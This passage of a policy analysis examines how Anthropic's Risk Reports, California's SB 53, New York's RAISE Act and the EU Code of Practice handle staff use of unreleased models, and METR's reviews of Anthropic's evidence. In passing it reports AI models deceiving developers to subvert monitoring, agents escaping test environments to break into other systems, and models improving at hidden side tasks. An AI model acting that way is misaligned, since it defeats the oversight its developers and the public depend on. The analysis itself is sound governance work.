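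The 30-day rule is also hard to check in this case. Anthropic published its system card and an update on alignment risk on 7 April. Assuming these were the required discussion, they were on time if Anthropic made its determination on or after 8 March, when staff had already been using the model for 12 days. The company has not published the date of the determination, so outsiders cannot verify that it met the deadline. They could do so if the 30 days ran from the first staff use.

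A similar question would hardly arise under version 3.4, because Anthropic could choose a coverage date in late January for a report published on 24 February, and the report would then not cover a model opened to staff on the day of publication. The policy would still require the next report to review the decision to open the model, including whether it looked reasonable given what the company had learned since.

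### What the August report had to cover

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, 171 days after the first and ten days before the six-month limit. Its coverage date, 15 July, was the earliest the policy allowed and fell one week after version 3.4 introduced coverage dates. The report did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later. thezvi remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

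The report described Model 2, which staff were already using heavily. The policy's two comparisons can give different answers for a model like this. The last Risk Report had covered Opus 4.6, and Model 2 was far more capable, so there was a good case that the new report had to include it. The requirement for a separate analysis within 30 days, though, depended on a comparison with every model whose risks Anthropic had publicly analyzed. Those included Mythos 5, which had a system card in June, and Model 2 was only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic could therefore reasonably have concluded that it did not have to publish an earlier update on Model 2, even though the public did not know the model existed.

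The public version was also worded more confidently than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up its research gets from AI at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. The two versions do not contradict each other, because the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for automated research at a doubling in the rate of progress, and the public could not see how close the company thought it was to that threshold.

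Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted a report and to share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. Under version 3.0, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the final unredacted report. The smaller group makes leaks less likely as the company grows, but leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organization GovAI considers the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

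### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so staff use is not deployment. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count either, so access for most contractors who rate a model's answers is probably not deployment. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. For Mythos Preview, that duty would have arisen on 7 April rather than in February, because 7 April is when Anthropic gave the model to partner organizations for their own security work.

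SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and comply with a framework that covers internal use separately. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

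This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring an assessment before staff use a model. A developer must have a procedure for reviewing risk before extensive internal use. But the law does not define "extensively", specify the tests or set a standard the model must meet. A company could describe a one-day review in its framework, carry it out and then give all its staff access to the model.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office in writing. A model that staff receive just after one summary may not appear in another for three months, so a pending period of 42 days could begin and end between summaries. The summaries are confidential and the law exempts them from public records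 requests, so outside researchers can't use them to learn about an internal model.

One duty can arise sooner, because developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This could happen during internal use, and the law does not require anyone to have been hurt. However, whether the risk has materially increased is a matter of judgment, and a developer could decide that a model hiding a minor rule violation did not meet that condition.

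Companies can also satisfy the law with a document other than their main safety policy, and Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for this. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whose complaints are listed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), objects that this framework is weaker and contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei replied that the company needs the flexibility. That is a fair reason to leave out particular tests or numbers, but a less convincing reason to make no commitment on internal deployments at all. Because the framework is separate, Anthropic's more detailed promises about Risk Reports may not be enforceable as part of its SB 53 framework. The company would still be liable for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk in either document.

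New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows SB 53, including on frameworks and periodic summaries of risk from internal use. Developers send these summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone much further. It defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as making it available to others, with exceptions for training, development and evaluation. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Using a new model to write product code would probably have counted as deployment, so the company would have had to consider that risk first. The amendments removed the prohibition and adopted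 California's approach. Neither state now bars staff from using a model before its assessment is finished.

Federal law could displace both statutes. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules.

### The EU code and the exemption for research

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a way to meet them. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

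The code is more explicit than the American laws about assessment during development. Signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they define throughout a model's life. The code suggests basing the trigger points on factors such as time, training compute, stages of development or user access. A company could therefore set a trigger point for when it opens a model to all staff, but it does not have to. It must complete the full assessment before it places the model on the EU market.

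The Model Report has the same deadline. In it, the developer explains to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable and how it has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. The developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim version on time. The AI Office may learn in detail how staff used a model before release, but only once the pre-release period is over. If a company never places a model on the market, as with Model 2, this rule does not require a Model Report.

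It is disputed whether the AI Act applies to a model at that stage. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exempts the testing of unreleased models, even when agents escape a test environment and break into other companies' systems.

The opposing argument relies partly on Recital 97 of the Act's explanatory text, which exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The code also calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, which would make little sense if the law applied only from release. But a recital helps interpret the articles of an EU law and cannot override them, and a voluntary code cannot extend the law. For ordinary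 tests before release, the legal text better supports the lawyers who rely on the exemption.

Their argument is weaker for everyday staff use. An employee who has a new model write code for a product or answer customer emails is not obviously researching, testing or developing that model. Under the Act, putting an AI system into service also includes supplying it in the EU for the company's own use. If employees in an EU office use an agent built on the new model for ordinary work, the company may already have put a system into service. No court appears to have decided the point.

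| Rule | Does it stop early staff use? | Must an assessment come first? | What must the developer report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Only as the developer's own framework provides, for extensive internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | As in California | Similar summaries to a state office |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Lighter tests at points the developer chooses, then a full assessment before market release | A Model Report when the model reaches the market |

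### A common report for internal use

A developer that operates in California, New York and Europe could end up describing the same internal model in three ways. Delaney and colleagues want a risk report with each substantially more capable or riskier internal model, and they propose a single standard for these reports that would suit all three sets of rules.

The proposed report covers two dangers, a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses it. For each, the developer considers means, motive and opportunity. Anthropic's early findings on Mythos Preview fit these categories. The model had become better at completing hidden side tasks (means), the review had found no coherent harmful goals (motive), and agents would soon be working with employees' permissions (opportunity). Reporting these findings together would have shown how much the case for opening the model to staff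 depended on a one-day search for harmful goals.

Linking the report to a new internal deployment is the most useful part of the proposal. A quarterly summary can miss the whole period when an assessment is pending, and a Model Report comes too late to influence it. But the developer would still decide which models were "substantially" more capable, before the assessment had measured the difference. A cautious developer could avoid this problem by writing a short report for every model it opens to all staff, and a longer one when the first results show a large jump in capability.

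### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

A developer's report is more credible if someone else has checked it. METR reviewed the August Risk Report in two parts. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

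The shared verdict of "low" risk is much less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low because the models cannot yet do great harm, the argument weakens with each more capable model, and staff receive that model before anyone outside the company has assessed it. The doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came from examples that the company had withheld from the public version.

METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could judge the company's reasoning but not independently check the facts behind it. METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review of the draft.

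For the other part, METR had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The threshold question was hard to settle because evidence this imprecise can't show whether a company is just below or just above a doubling.

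Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version of the report is significantly redacted. Otherwise, a review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

In its May review of the case for Opus 4.6, and again in October and November, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but disputed part of the argument for it. METR's agreement is real evidence that Anthropic's models were not catastrophically dangerous at the time, but it gives little reason to expect that Anthropic's reports would reveal the danger if a later model were that dangerous. The November review also came 113 days after the coverage date, and staff could have moved on to newer models by then.

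### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Evaluators who work inside a company do not have to wait for its report. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. Such access could let evaluators learn about a new model when ordinary employees do and examine how staff use it while the determination is pending.

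METR's work on the pace of research illustrates what such a team can examine. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting two days before the August Risk Report came out. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

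METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

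That concern is legitimate, since publishing the details of a faster research method might speed up the race that Anthropic wants to slow. But with the redactions, readers who previously had to rely on Anthropic's judgment now have to rely on METR's. That is an improvement, because METR has less reason to be reassuring. However, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't offer a better one without seeing the evidence.

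Under the arrangement announced in October, Anthropic can't veto the METR team's reports but can require narrow redactions. How narrow they are will matter most for a model the company has not announced. Before 14 August, the existence of Model 2 was not public. If Anthropic could treat a fact like that as confidential, an evaluator worried about such a model might be able to publish only a general warning, without naming the model or describing the evidence.

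Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits the team's access but not its authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, while METR can only advise and publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The company has held early discussions with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

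OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in mid-November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, so an assessor hired to study one danger may not see evidence about another. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks would make little difference to a general study of OpenAI's safeguards, but it could hold back a warning about a model that staff are already using until after the model's capability assessment is finished.
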